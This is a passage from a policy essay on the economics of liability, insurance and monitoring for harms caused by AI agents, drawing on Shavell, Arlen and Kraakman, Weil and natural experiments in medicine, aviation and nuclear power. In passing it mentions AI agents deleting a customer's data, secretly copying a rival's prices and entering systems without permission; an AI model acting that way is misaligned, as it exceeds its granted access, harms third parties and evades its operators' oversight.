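
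## Economic models of liability, care and monitoring

An order to keep logs or pay for audits usually comes after the harm, but a company decides how thoroughly to test an agent before anything goes wrong, partly based on what a failure might cost it. Since the early 1970s, economists have used simple models to work out how liability rules affect such decisions. The basic models leave out intentions and include only the cost of care, the chance and size of harm, and the rule about who pays for it.

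### The accident model

A firm chooses how much to spend on care, x. With probability p(x), an accident then causes a loss of size L. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, takes the social aim to be the lowest possible total of spending on care and expected harm:

minimise x + p(x)L

At the best level of care, x*, one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by one dollar. Beyond that point, each additional dollar of care reduces expected harm by less than a dollar.

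Under strict liability, the firm pays for its care and for any harm it causes, so its own expected cost is also x + p(x)L. It therefore chooses x*.

Under negligence, the firm pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose courts require x*, the level of care that minimizes x + p(x)L. A firm that complies pays only x*. A firm that takes less care expects to pay x + p(x)L, which is at least x* + p(x*)L and therefore more than x*, so the firm complies. It has no reason to exceed the standard, because meeting it is enough to avoid liability.

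Suppose the developer of a coding agent can buy a safeguard for $1 million that cuts the chance of a $100 million loss from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Expected harm falls by $1.5 million, from $2 million to $500,000, so the safeguard is worth buying. The table gives the developer's expected costs, assuming that courts treat going without the safeguard as negligent.

| Rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
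|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| Negligence | $2 million | $1 million |

The developer buys the safeguard under either rule. This result assumes that the developer knows the risk, cares only about its average costs and can pay for the whole loss. It also assumes that victims always sue and that courts make no mistakes.

### When courts make mistakes

Courts need less information under strict liability, because they only have to measure the harm. Under negligence they also have to find out how much care the firm took and how much it should have taken.

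Suppose the developer could instead buy a basic filter for $200,000 that cuts the chance of the loss to 1.5 percent. If courts mistakenly accept the filter as reasonable care, a developer under a negligence rule buys only the filter. Under strict liability, the developer would still buy the better safeguard, because its expected costs would be $1.5 million with that safeguard and $1.7 million with the filter.

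Courts can also demand too much. A system that costs $1.3 million and cuts the chance of harm to 0.4 percent is worse value than the $1 million safeguard. But if courts require it, the developer will buy it, because meeting the standard protects it from liability and $1.3 million is less than the $1.5 million it would expect to pay for the cheaper safeguard plus damages. If the required system cost $2 million, the developer would ignore the standard and buy the cheaper safeguard.

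A developer that can't predict how a court will assess its care will usually take extra care, as long as the court's errors are not too large. Extra care reduces both the chance of an accident and the chance that a court will wrongly find the developer negligent.

Some kinds of care are very hard for a court to observe. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For an AI developer, an example might be how attentively engineers read an agent's logs. Courts can't enforce a standard for care they can't observe, so a negligence rule gives the developer little reason to have the logs read attentively. Strict liability gives it a reason, because preventing harm saves the developer money whether or not anyone could prove how it was prevented.

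Strict liability is more sensitive than negligence to mistakes about the size of the harm. If a court refuses to count $40 million of the loss because it consists of missed bookings and other purely financial damage, the developer's liability falls to $60 million. The safeguard then saves the developer only $900,000 in expected liability, so the developer does not buy it. Under negligence, the developer would still buy the safeguard, because going without it would cost an expected $1.2 million.

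### How much to deploy

The two rules also differ in how they affect the amount of an activity that firms undertake. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of careful drivers who sometimes hit pedestrians anyway. Under negligence these drivers pay nothing, so they have no reason to consider the risk to pedestrians when deciding whether to go for a drive.

If z is the number of times a firm carries out the activity and b(z) is the benefit it gets, the social aim becomes:

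maximise b(z) − z(x + p(x)L)

The firm should repeat the activity until the benefit of doing it once more falls to x* + p(x*)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm that care does not prevent. Strict liability leads the firm to stop there. Under negligence, the firm pays only for care, so it continues until the benefit falls to x*.

Suppose the figures for the coding agent apply to each large customer, so every deployment requires a $1 million safeguard and still causes $500,000 of expected harm. A deployment that earns the developer $1.2 million before these costs is profitable under negligence, although it leaves society $300,000 worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would turn it down because it would also have to pay for the harm.

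When a firm sells agents under a negligence rule, the price does not include the harm that remains after reasonable care, so customers buy too many. If the victims are the customers and they understand the risk, they will buy the right number under either negligence or strict liability. If they underestimate the risk, only strict liability corrects the price. PocketOS was a customer that apparently underestimated the risk, since Crane thought his company was protected. The rental firms were victims who had not bought the agent.

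Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, rejects the second condition. The model supports him because the total harm that remains after reasonable care grows as an activity spreads. If a court refused to apply strict liability to coding agents because every software company now uses them, it would be declining to control the activity just as its total harm became large.

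This argument for strict liability assumes that the developer and its customers receive all the benefits of a deployment. If other people benefit without paying, as when an agent repairs free software that thousands of companies use, a developer that pays for all the harm may deploy too little.

Victims can also take care. PocketOS could have kept a recent backup elsewhere, and full compensation would have weakened its reason to do so. Courts can restore that reason by denying or reducing compensation to careless victims. But victims who take reasonable care and expect full compensation may still expose themselves to the risk too often. Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on care and harm can give both injurers and victims the right incentives about how much to engage in the risky activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss.

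One way around this is to make the injurer pay the state while victims bear their own losses or insure against them. In 2020 Shavell proposed such a system for self-driving cars. It would give injurers and victims good incentives, but a rental firm that lost a day's business would receive nothing from the developer.

### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 in liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

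If the developer of the coding agent has only $40 million, its expected liability is 2 percent of $40 million, or $800,000, without the safeguard and $200,000 with it. Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the developer $600,000 but costs $1 million, so the developer does not buy it, although it would prevent $1.5 million of expected harm.

| Developer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
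|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $600,000 | $800,000 |
| $60 million | $900,000 | $1.2 million |
| $100 million | $1.5 million | $2 million |

The developer buys the safeguard only if the saving exceeds $1 million. With $60 million in assets, it would buy the safeguard under negligence but not under strict liability, because reasonable care removes liability completely under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability. For simplicity, Shavell assumes that care does not reduce the money available to pay victims. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that the comparison between the rules can change if it does. In this example, the developer still buys the safeguard only under negligence, even if the $1 million comes out of its $60 million.

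A judgment-proof firm will also undertake too many risky projects. The developer with $40 million can skip the safeguard and expect to pay for only $800,000 of the $2 million in expected harm, so it will accept any deployment that earns more than $800,000.

Insurance could cover the difference, but the developer has little reason to buy it. If the risk each year is the same as in the example, full cover would cost at least $500,000 a year if the developer also bought the safeguard and $2 million if it did not. Buying both the safeguard and the insurance is cheaper, but the total of $1.5 million is still almost twice what the developer expects to lose without insurance. Most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims.

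A legislature could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can see whether the developer has the safeguard, it will charge $1.5 million less for a developer that has it, and the developer will buy the safeguard. If the insurer can't tell, the premium will be the same either way and the developer won't buy the safeguard.

Compulsory insurance can make a firm less careful. Suppose the safeguard cost only $500,000. An uninsured developer with $40 million would buy it to save $600,000, but a fully insured developer would not buy it if its insurer could not observe its care.

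An insurer can fairly easily check whether an AI agent must ask permission before deleting data. It would find it harder to check whether employees take alerts seriously, just as the insurer in Shavell's example struggles to tell how well a utility trains the operators of its nuclear plant. Compulsory insurance for AI will therefore work best if insurers can inspect logs and test the agents.

Another remedy is to require firms to have a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can exclude firms whose activities are worthwhile. A requirement of $100 million would exclude the developer with $40 million even if it was willing to buy the safeguard and pay for the remaining expected harm.

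The law can also hold a richer party liable for the judgment-proof firm's accidents. This reduces risk only if the richer party can influence what the firm does. A model supplier that can suspend a careless customer's access is a better candidate for this liability than an investor who only receives an annual report.

### Damages for disasters nobody could pay for

No company or insurer could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such catastrophes. He proposes that courts charge developers for this risk before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that developers can pay for.

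Suppose an AI system has a weakness with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 5 percent chance of causing a $10 million accident first. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million, but the developer will ignore nearly all of it because it could never pay $1 trillion in damages. If a court would add $2 billion in punitive damages to the $10 million in compensation for the smaller accident, the developer's expected punitive payment is also $100 million. The smaller accident is a near miss for the disaster, and the punitive damages make the developer take the disaster into account.

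The award depends on the probability of disaster, which is very hard to estimate. If that probability is one in 100,000 instead, the award should be $200 million. Courts have no record of past AI catastrophes to help them decide which estimate is right. The developer must also be able to pay. If the smaller accident had only a 0.1 percent chance of happening, the award would have to be $100 billion, and many developers would again be judgment-proof.

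Developers might also prevent only the accidents that lead to lawsuits. A filter that blocked the $10 million accident without fixing the underlying weakness would save the developer as much in expected damages as a real repair. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges that liability could encourage companies to eliminate the smaller accidents that warn of a catastrophe without doing much to prevent the catastrophe itself. He would make punitive damages depend heavily on an elasticity, which here measures how much the uninsurable risk falls when the compensable harm falls. The award should be large if halving the smaller accidents also halves the risk of disaster. If that risk stays the same, punitive damages would reward precautions that don't reduce it.

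This correction is sensible, but it requires courts to know how two risks in a poorly understood system are related. Weil's proposal also departs from current US law. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* explains that current law requires provable negligence and tightly limits punitive damages.

Weil now proposes combining punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the required coverage would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Insurance could help cover damages that a developer cannot pay, but some US jurisdictions do not allow insurance against punitive damages, so their legislatures would also have to change that rule.

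### Rules that reward not looking

All these calculations assume that the developer knows how dangerous its agent is. In practice the developer has to find out, and some liability rules make finding out a bad investment.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a new agent is dangerous. If it is, the $1 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $100 million loss from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, as before. If it is not, there is no risk for the safeguard to reduce. A test that reveals whether the agent is dangerous costs $100,000.

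Without the test, society's cheapest option is to skip the safeguard and accept $1 million in expected harm. Buying the safeguard for every agent would cost $1.25 million, including the harm it did not prevent. With the test, the developer can buy the safeguard only when it is needed, and the expected total falls to $850,000. The developer should therefore run the test, but whether it does depends on the liability rule.

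| Rule | Developer's expected cost without testing | With testing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1 million | $850,000 |
| Liability only for known risks | $0 | $600,000 |
| Negligence judged by the actual danger | $1 million | $600,000 |

If the developer is liable only for risks it knew about, it pays nothing as long as it doesn't know. Testing would cost $100,000 and, half the time, would require it to spend another $1 million on the safeguard. So it will not test, and society loses $150,000 on average.

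Shavell (1992) analysed this kind of decision in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reports his finding that strict liability leads firms to acquire the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. The result under negligence depends on the details of the rule, which works well if courts treat failing to carry out worthwhile tests as careless.

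Negligence can also encourage too much testing. If the test cost $400,000, it would not be worth running, because it would raise society's expected total cost to $1.15 million. Under the last rule in the table, the developer would run it anyway, because testing would reduce its own expected cost from $1 million to $900,000. The developer could skip the safeguard if the result was harmless, and avoid liability by buying the safeguard if the result was dangerous.

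Criminal offences that require knowledge or recklessness have the same weakness as the rule about known risks, as do corporate liability rules based only on what employees knew. The rule on wilful blindness usually helps only if a prosecutor can show that someone suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. A developer that never sets up a testing team may have no such suspicions. There are good moral reasons to require knowledge before convicting anyone of a serious crime, but legislatures that require it need some other way to make companies test their systems.

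Insurance can discourage testing even under strict liability. In the example, a developer that did not test its agent could buy full insurance for a fixed $1 million. A developer that tested first would pay $100,000 if the agent was harmless and $1.6 million if it was dangerous, counting the test, the safeguard and the premium. Testing costs less on average, but a cautious developer may prefer the fixed payment. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call the danger of learning that one is a bad risk "classification risk". They show that without insurance, both strict liability and negligence encourage risk-averse firms to become informed, but that insurance can make information unprofitable for these firms under either rule. A law that requires AI developers to buy insurance should therefore also require them to test.

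### When monitoring raises the bill

Testing reveals risks before harm occurs, whereas monitoring reveals wrongs that have already happened and can expose a company to penalties it would otherwise have escaped. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) analyses this problem for crimes by employees.

Suppose a company's agents commit 10 wrongs a year, such as copying data from systems they have no permission to enter, and outsiders detect 10 percent of them. The company then expects one fine a year. A monitoring system would cut the wrongs to 6, but its records would raise the chance of detection to 40 percent. The company would then expect 2.4 fines a year, so monitoring would more than double its expected fines even though it prevented four wrongs.

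The company would gain from monitoring only if the number of wrongs fell below 2.5 and the saving in fines covered the cost of the system. Larger fines do not help, because if the fine is ten times as high, monitoring raises the expected penalty by ten times as much.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, distinguish two kinds of measures a company can take. Preventive measures make wrongs harder or less rewarding without changing the chance that the authorities catch the company. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, raise that chance. In their analysis, strict liability works well for prevention because the company knows better than a court which measures are worth the money. It works badly for policing because of its "perverse effects".

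Giving a coding agent an access token with narrower permissions is a preventive measure, while keeping a log that reveals intrusions is partly a policing measure. Strict liability therefore gives a developer good reason to restrict its agent's access, but only a weak incentive to record how the agent uses the access it has.

This problem mainly affects wrongs that might otherwise stay hidden. PocketOS noticed the deletion almost at once, so better logs could not have made discovery more likely. The risk from keeping logs is much greater for the freight company whose agent secretly copied a rival's prices, because they could expose the copying.

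Arlen and Kraakman recommend a "composite" rule, under which a company pays a high penalty for each detected wrong if it failed to monitor and report, and a lower penalty if it did both. The lower penalty should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that the penalties for detected wrongs also cover the undetected ones.

Suppose each wrong causes $1 million of harm and monitoring costs $1 million a year. The reduced penalty is then $1 million divided by 0.4, or $2.5 million.

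| Penalty for each detected wrong | Company's expected cost without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $3.4 million |
| $10 million | $10 million | $25 million |
| $12 million, or $2.5 million for companies that monitor and report | $12 million | $7 million |

Only the last penalty scheme makes monitoring worthwhile for the company. Monitoring is also worthwhile for society, because it costs $1 million and prevents $4 million of harm. With the reduced penalty, the company also pays an expected $6 million for the six remaining wrongs, which equals the harm they cause, so it will run the agents only if they are worth that cost.

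Complete immunity would also encourage monitoring, but the company would no longer pay for the remaining $6 million of harm. By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had given companies some form of legal privilege for their environmental audits, and some went further and granted immunity for violations that companies found, disclosed and corrected. The federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 already reduced penalties for companies with compliance programmes. Arlen and Kraakman thought that neither the audit privileges nor the guidelines gave companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

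The same choice now arises for AI. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes three approaches to harm by AI agents: ordinary tort liability, immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure, and no-fault funds that compensate victims quickly. Arlen and Kraakman's reasoning implies that reduced penalties are a better reward for audits than immunity. A no-fault fund helps victims, but if every developer pays the same contribution, none of them saves money by being careful.

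A duty to monitor, backed by a penalty for failing to investigate, also makes credible a company's promise to investigate every wrong. Without the penalty, the company may change its mind after a wrong occurs, because an investigation can then only increase its liability. In Arlen and Kraakman's model, the promise's credibility matters because employees who expect an investigation are less likely to misbehave.

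That part of the theory may not apply to AI agents, which do not lose their jobs or go to prison. Monitoring can still reduce their wrongs if it stops an action in progress or shows engineers what to correct. The fall from 10 wrongs to 6 therefore depends on whether anyone acts on the logs. A duty only to collect them would lead to few corrections.

The composite rule is also harder to administer than strict liability, because someone has to decide what counts as adequate monitoring and estimate how likely detection is. If the standard is too vague, companies will set up a cheap monitoring programme that only appears adequate and claim the reduced penalty.

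### Developer, deployer and user

Several companies can usually prevent the same accident. In the simplest case, only one of them needs to act, and liability should fall on the one that can do so most cheaply. If adding a confirmation step would cost the developer $1 million, and achieving the same result would cost 50 deployers $100,000 each, or $5 million in total, the developer should add it.

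The law may not have to choose the right party to hold liable if the companies can bargain. Deployers who expected to pay for accidents would offer the developer more for a safer agent, provided they understand the risk, can write a suitable contract and can pay for the harm. A deployer with $40 million would gain only $600,000 from the safeguard in the earlier example, so it would not pay the developer $1 million to install it. The case for holding the developer liable is therefore strongest when its customers are small or poorly informed.

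Dividing the damages can weaken each company's incentive to take care. Suppose the developer and the deployer are each strictly liable for half the $100 million loss. The $1 million safeguard now saves the developer only $750,000, so the developer does not buy it, although it would if it were liable for the whole loss. A negligence rule avoids this problem when courts can set a standard for each company. If the deployer meets its standard and the developer does not, the developer pays for the whole loss, which gives it a full incentive to comply.

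Uncertainty about who caused the harm can also leave no one liable. If the probability of having caused it is 40 percent for the developer, 35 percent for the deployer and 25 percent for the user, a court that considers them separately will hold none of them liable, because none is more likely than not to be the cause. Companies that expect this result have little reason to be careful or to keep records that would show who caused the harm. Courts could avoid this by dividing the damages in proportion to those probabilities, much as the court in *Sindell* used market shares.

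Guerra, Parisi and Pi's *Liability for Robots* (2022) applies the formal accident model to robots. It proposes that operators and victims bear the losses from accidents their own negligence causes, and that the manufacturer pays for the rest. This gives operators a reason to be careful and the manufacturer a reason to invest in safer machines. For a coding agent, the deployer would pay if it had carelessly ignored a warning, and the developer would pay if everyone had behaved reasonably. The proposal depends on courts recognising a deployer's negligence correctly. If they find negligence too readily, the developer can pass most of its losses to its customers.

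### Regulation before harm

Regulators can require precautions without waiting for an accident. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better:

- whether companies or regulators know more about the risk
- whether companies could pay for the harm
- whether they might escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

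Developers usually know more than regulators about their own agents, which favours liability. A regulator that required one particular safeguard might choose the wrong one or keep requiring it after better ones appeared. Liability can also be cheaper to run, because courts deal only with cases where something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to supervise careful companies too. But Shavell's 2005 survey cites estimates that it costs a dollar or more to deliver each dollar that victims receive.

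The other factors favour regulation for the most serious risks. No developer could pay for a catastrophe, and victims may never sue over small or hidden harms. Shavell imagines a precaution costing 1 that would almost eliminate an otherwise certain loss of 100. If a lawsuit costs the victim 200, the victim does not sue, so the firm does not take the precaution. A rental firm that lost one Saturday's bookings could likewise find that suing would cost more than it lost.

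Legal scholars disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first for AI. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) responds to an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil prefers liability because it makes developers account for the risks they impose on others. His argument is strong for harms that developers can pay for and victims can trace, but weaker for catastrophes, where his proposal depends on probabilities that courts can't yet estimate.

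Liability and regulation can also support each other. If liability already leads the riskiest companies to do more than the minimum, regulators can set a lower minimum and spare low-risk companies unnecessary expense. Regulation alone has the same weakness as negligence, because a company that follows the rules pays nothing for the harm that remains and may deploy too much.

A regulator can require tests before a coding agent's release and logs afterwards without knowing the best way to build one. It could let the developer choose the safeguards and still make the developer pay when the safeguards failed.

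## What past changes in liability did to safety

The accident model predicts that people take more care when they must pay for the harm they cause, and less when someone else pays. Economists have tested this by comparing people whose liability was changed by a law or lawsuit with similar people whose liability stayed the same, before and after the change. These natural experiments come from other fields because, as Haykel notes, American tort law has rarely been applied to software so far.

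### Malpractice reforms and childbirth

Many people blame the high rate of caesarean sections in the United States on "defensive medicine", procedures that doctors perform to protect themselves from lawsuits. If they are right, caesareans should become rarer when a state limits what patients can win. Currie and MacLeod (2006) tested this in *First Do No Harm?* using US birth records from 1989 to 2001. They compared births before and after states changed their laws, allowing for differences between counties, separate trends in each state and the mothers' characteristics.

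Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect the full damages from one rich defendant, even if that defendant bears only a small share of the fault. The reforms that Currie and MacLeod studied allowed this only if the defendant was at least half responsible. These reforms cut C-sections by 7 percent and preventable complications by 13 percent. Caps on damages for pain and suffering had the opposite effect, raising the C-section rate by about 5 percent and preventable complications by about 6 percent.

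In their explanation, a C-section earns a doctor roughly twice as much as a normal delivery and often takes less time. Doctors therefore have a financial reason to operate in borderline cases, while fear of a lawsuit discourages it. A cap on damages reduces that fear. The other reform ties what doctors owe more closely to their own conduct, which gives them a reason to be careful. Both results fit the accident model. Dividing damages weakened incentives when a developer and a deployer each paid a fixed half, but these results also show that it need not do so if the division follows fault.

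Two checks support this reading. The reforms did not affect complications that a doctor cannot prevent, such as breech births, and new laws made no difference in the year before they took effect. But the link between caps and complications weakened when Currie and MacLeod left out certain large states, and neither reform changed newborns' health scores. In *The C-Section Epidemic*, Safrin (2018) found that women were no less likely to have a C-section in states with caps, although comparing national rates cannot show what the caps caused. An earlier study of elderly heart patients by Kessler and McClellan found that malpractice reforms cut medical costs without significantly affecting health. A reform's effect seems to depend on the doctor's other incentives.

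The childbirth results are more surprising because obstetricians are insured. Their premiums depend on specialty and area, not on their individual records, and claims rarely exceed what the insurance covers. If only payments mattered, as the basic model assumes, a cap on damages should hardly change what doctors do. Currie and MacLeod suggest that doctors fear harms they cannot insure against, including lost time, distress and damage to their reputation. Every malpractice payment made on a doctor's behalf is recorded in a national database that hospitals can search. A similar register of AI incidents might make companies more careful even if their insurers pay every claim.

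### Small aircraft after 1994

In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used the cutoff to study pilots. Manufacturers had designed and built these planes long before, so the law could not change how carefully they had done it, only whether pilots and owners could expect compensation.

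In a sample of 20,000 aircraft followed from 1982 to 2003, losing the right to sue cut the yearly chance of an accident by about 11 percent, from a base of roughly 0.7 percent. Planes that turned 18 in the years after the law showed almost the same drop, and a test that pretended the law had passed in 1987 found no drop. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes found a drop of about 15 percent, but it was not statistically significant. In Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok gives the published article's figure as 13.6 percent.

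Pilots also cut night flying, which had made up about 13 percent of hours flown, by about two-thirds, and owners retired old planes sooner. Helland and Tabarrok studied other habits by looking at accidents that investigators attributed to weather alone, since these should strike careful and careless pilots more or less alike. In these accidents, planes past the cutoff were more likely to have had a recent inspection, and their pilots were more likely to have filed a flight plan and worn seat belts. The 2008 paper found a decline only in minor accidents, and its estimate that these almost disappeared is too large to believe, as the paper acknowledges.

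These findings support the prediction that compensation makes victims less careful, and therefore support reducing damages for careless victims. They don't show whether manufacturers would build new planes less carefully without liability. An AI developer can change its product long after the sale, so a similar exemption would probably affect how careful both the developer and the customer are.

Liability can also keep old products in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that aircraft makers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. They estimate that this cut sales of new planes by 90 percent, leaving an older fleet that raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. There was also an oil shock and a deep recession in those years, so liability may not explain the whole fall in sales. The basic model predicts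 that strict liability will reduce a dangerous activity, but it doesn't account for people continuing the activity with older equipment. AI developers can avoid some of this problem by withdrawing old models, which aircraft makers could not do with planes they had sold.

### Medical implants and device lawsuits

In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Other suppliers saw that they could be sued too and began to withdraw from the market for all kinds of implants.

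Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the bankruptcy. They excluded jaw and breast implants, which were at the centre of the lawsuits. In the 2019 version of the study, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. American firms' patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers, so a general loss of interest in implants does not explain the result. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall.

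In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability unless they helped design or make the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the loss of devices that the lawsuits kept from being developed cost at least $4.1 billion a year. This estimate does not subtract any injuries those devices would have caused, so it does not show that the lawsuits did more harm than good.

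The episode supports the economists' warning about judgment-proof firms and the richer parties behind them. DuPont could pay, but it did not design the implants, and its simplest precaution was to stop supplying the material. Galasso and Luo think the same problem could easily arise in AI, because AI start-ups may go bankrupt and the harms are hard to predict. A company that sells one language model to many industries might similarly refuse to serve hospitals. But unlike DuPont, it can retrain its product to behave more safely, so exempting all model developers from liability would exempt companies that have control over safety. The 1998 law's distinction between supplying a material and helping to design the product would fit AI better than a blanket exemption.

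Lawsuits against the makers themselves had a more limited effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo 2024, published in 2026) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. During major litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants became about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the category under litigation. Applications recovered soon afterwards, other product categories were unaffected, and the firms did not patent less. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were safer, judging by reports of deaths and injuries.

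The last result supports the prediction that liability encourages care, but the delay is a drawback that the basic model omits. The delay may partly reflect legal advice, since plaintiffs in some states can use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. A seven-year delay is tolerable for some devices, but a coding agent may go through dozens of versions in that time.

Galasso and Luo also found that whether reports of medical device failures were public significantly affected the likelihood of lawsuits, presumably because lawyers cannot act on failures they never hear about. Between 1999 and 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration kept some of these reports in a database it did not disclose to the public. Liability for AI systems will be similarly uneven if some developers' incidents become public and others' do not.

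### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the nearest precedent for harm that is very rare and very large. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how a US law of 1957, since amended, deals with it. Reactor owners take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release they must waive most of their legal defences. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor. This makes about $15.5 billion available:

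$500 million + 95 × $158 million ≈ $15.5 billion

A surcharge can raise the total available for compensation to $16.3 billion. Reactor owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay the remaining victims. No American nuclear accident has come close to the limit. The largest set of claims, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million. But the Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, and the limit for an American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Supporters value the assured compensation, while critics call the cap a subsidy.

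The Price-Anderson Act gives owners little financial reason to make their own reactors safer. If an accident used up the whole fund, the careless owner would pay $158 million toward the shared layer, the same as every careful owner. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* that an owner who spends $15 million on a filter for a reactor's vents gets no reduction in the insurance premium. The average premium was then $830,000 a year, so the filter would take 18 years to pay for itself even if the insurance became free. Dubin and Rothwell (1987) conclude in *Preparing for the Improbable* that larger shared payments would give owners a stronger incentive to install safety systems quickly.

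Owners also have reasons other than liability to take care, as one study of nuclear power suggests. After states opened their electricity markets, regulated utilities sold about half of American reactors to independent producers. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the sold reactors, before and after the sale, with reactors that were not sold. Safety improved, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. Both groups were under the Price-Anderson Act, so a change in accident liability is an unlikely explanation. Hausman points instead to shutdowns, which cost a producer selling at market prices a lot of revenue. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that takes an unsafe system out of service until its developer fixes it.

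The shared payments also give owners a reason to watch one another. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the nuclear insurers' pool sends specialised engineers to inspect plants, and how the industry set up its own inspection body. That body once helped get a utility's top executives dismissed by telling the board and the regulator about warnings the executives had ignored. Trout wants a similar scheme for developers of the most advanced AI models, with compulsory insurance and strict but capped liability for catastrophes.

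Trout argues that a liability cap need not make developers careless if it is set well above what they could pay anyway. An insured developer's care would then depend largely on its insurer. Nobody can tell from the nuclear record how much of that industry's safety came from insurers, because the government also licenses and inspects every reactor and no comparable group of American plants has operated without the cap.

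Two further differences weaken the analogy with nuclear energy. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident that insurance should cover, whereas a release of radiation is fairly easy to recognise.

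### How insurers treat AI

American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson scheme covers them. Insurers have begun to exclude AI too, but no comparable scheme replaces that cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, made three AI exclusions available for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI, according to the company's description in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). The other two remove only part of that cover.

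Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use these exclusions or their own versions. A review of state filings by the middle of the year found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states. Rosanes (2026) adds in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, was available to replace the lost cover. Filings record which exclusions insurers may use, so they don't show how many customers have lost protection. A lawyer told Jergler in July that this might not become clear until policies came up for renewal.

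*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies. For cases like the PocketOS deletion, this matters more than the exclusions in general liability policies, because standard general liability policies do not treat electronic data as tangible property anyway. In Britain, by contrast, some insurers now state expressly that their policies cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

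It is unclear whether any insurer charges less for safer AI systems. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies and that insurers are excluding AI from their cover faster than they are adding it. Her company hopes to supply the evidence insurers need to price the risk, so she has an interest in stressing the gap, but her account fits the spread of exclusions. Insurers would have less reason to exclude careful companies along with careless ones if they could tell them apart.

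A blanket insurance exclusion for AI applies whenever AI was involved, however well anyone tested or monitored it. A rich company still has good reason to be careful, but one without enough assets to pay damages may go bankrupt, as Vitek did, and leave its victims unpaid. Even once the market matures, careful companies may not pay lower premiums. Malpractice insurance was decades old when Currie and MacLeod found that doctors' premiums did not depend on their individual records.

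### Measuring the effect on AI

The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to AI than their size. A doctor's fees, a pilot's fear of death and a reactor owner's lost revenue all influenced how they responded to liability. AI companies face a different mix of pressures, including competition to release new models.

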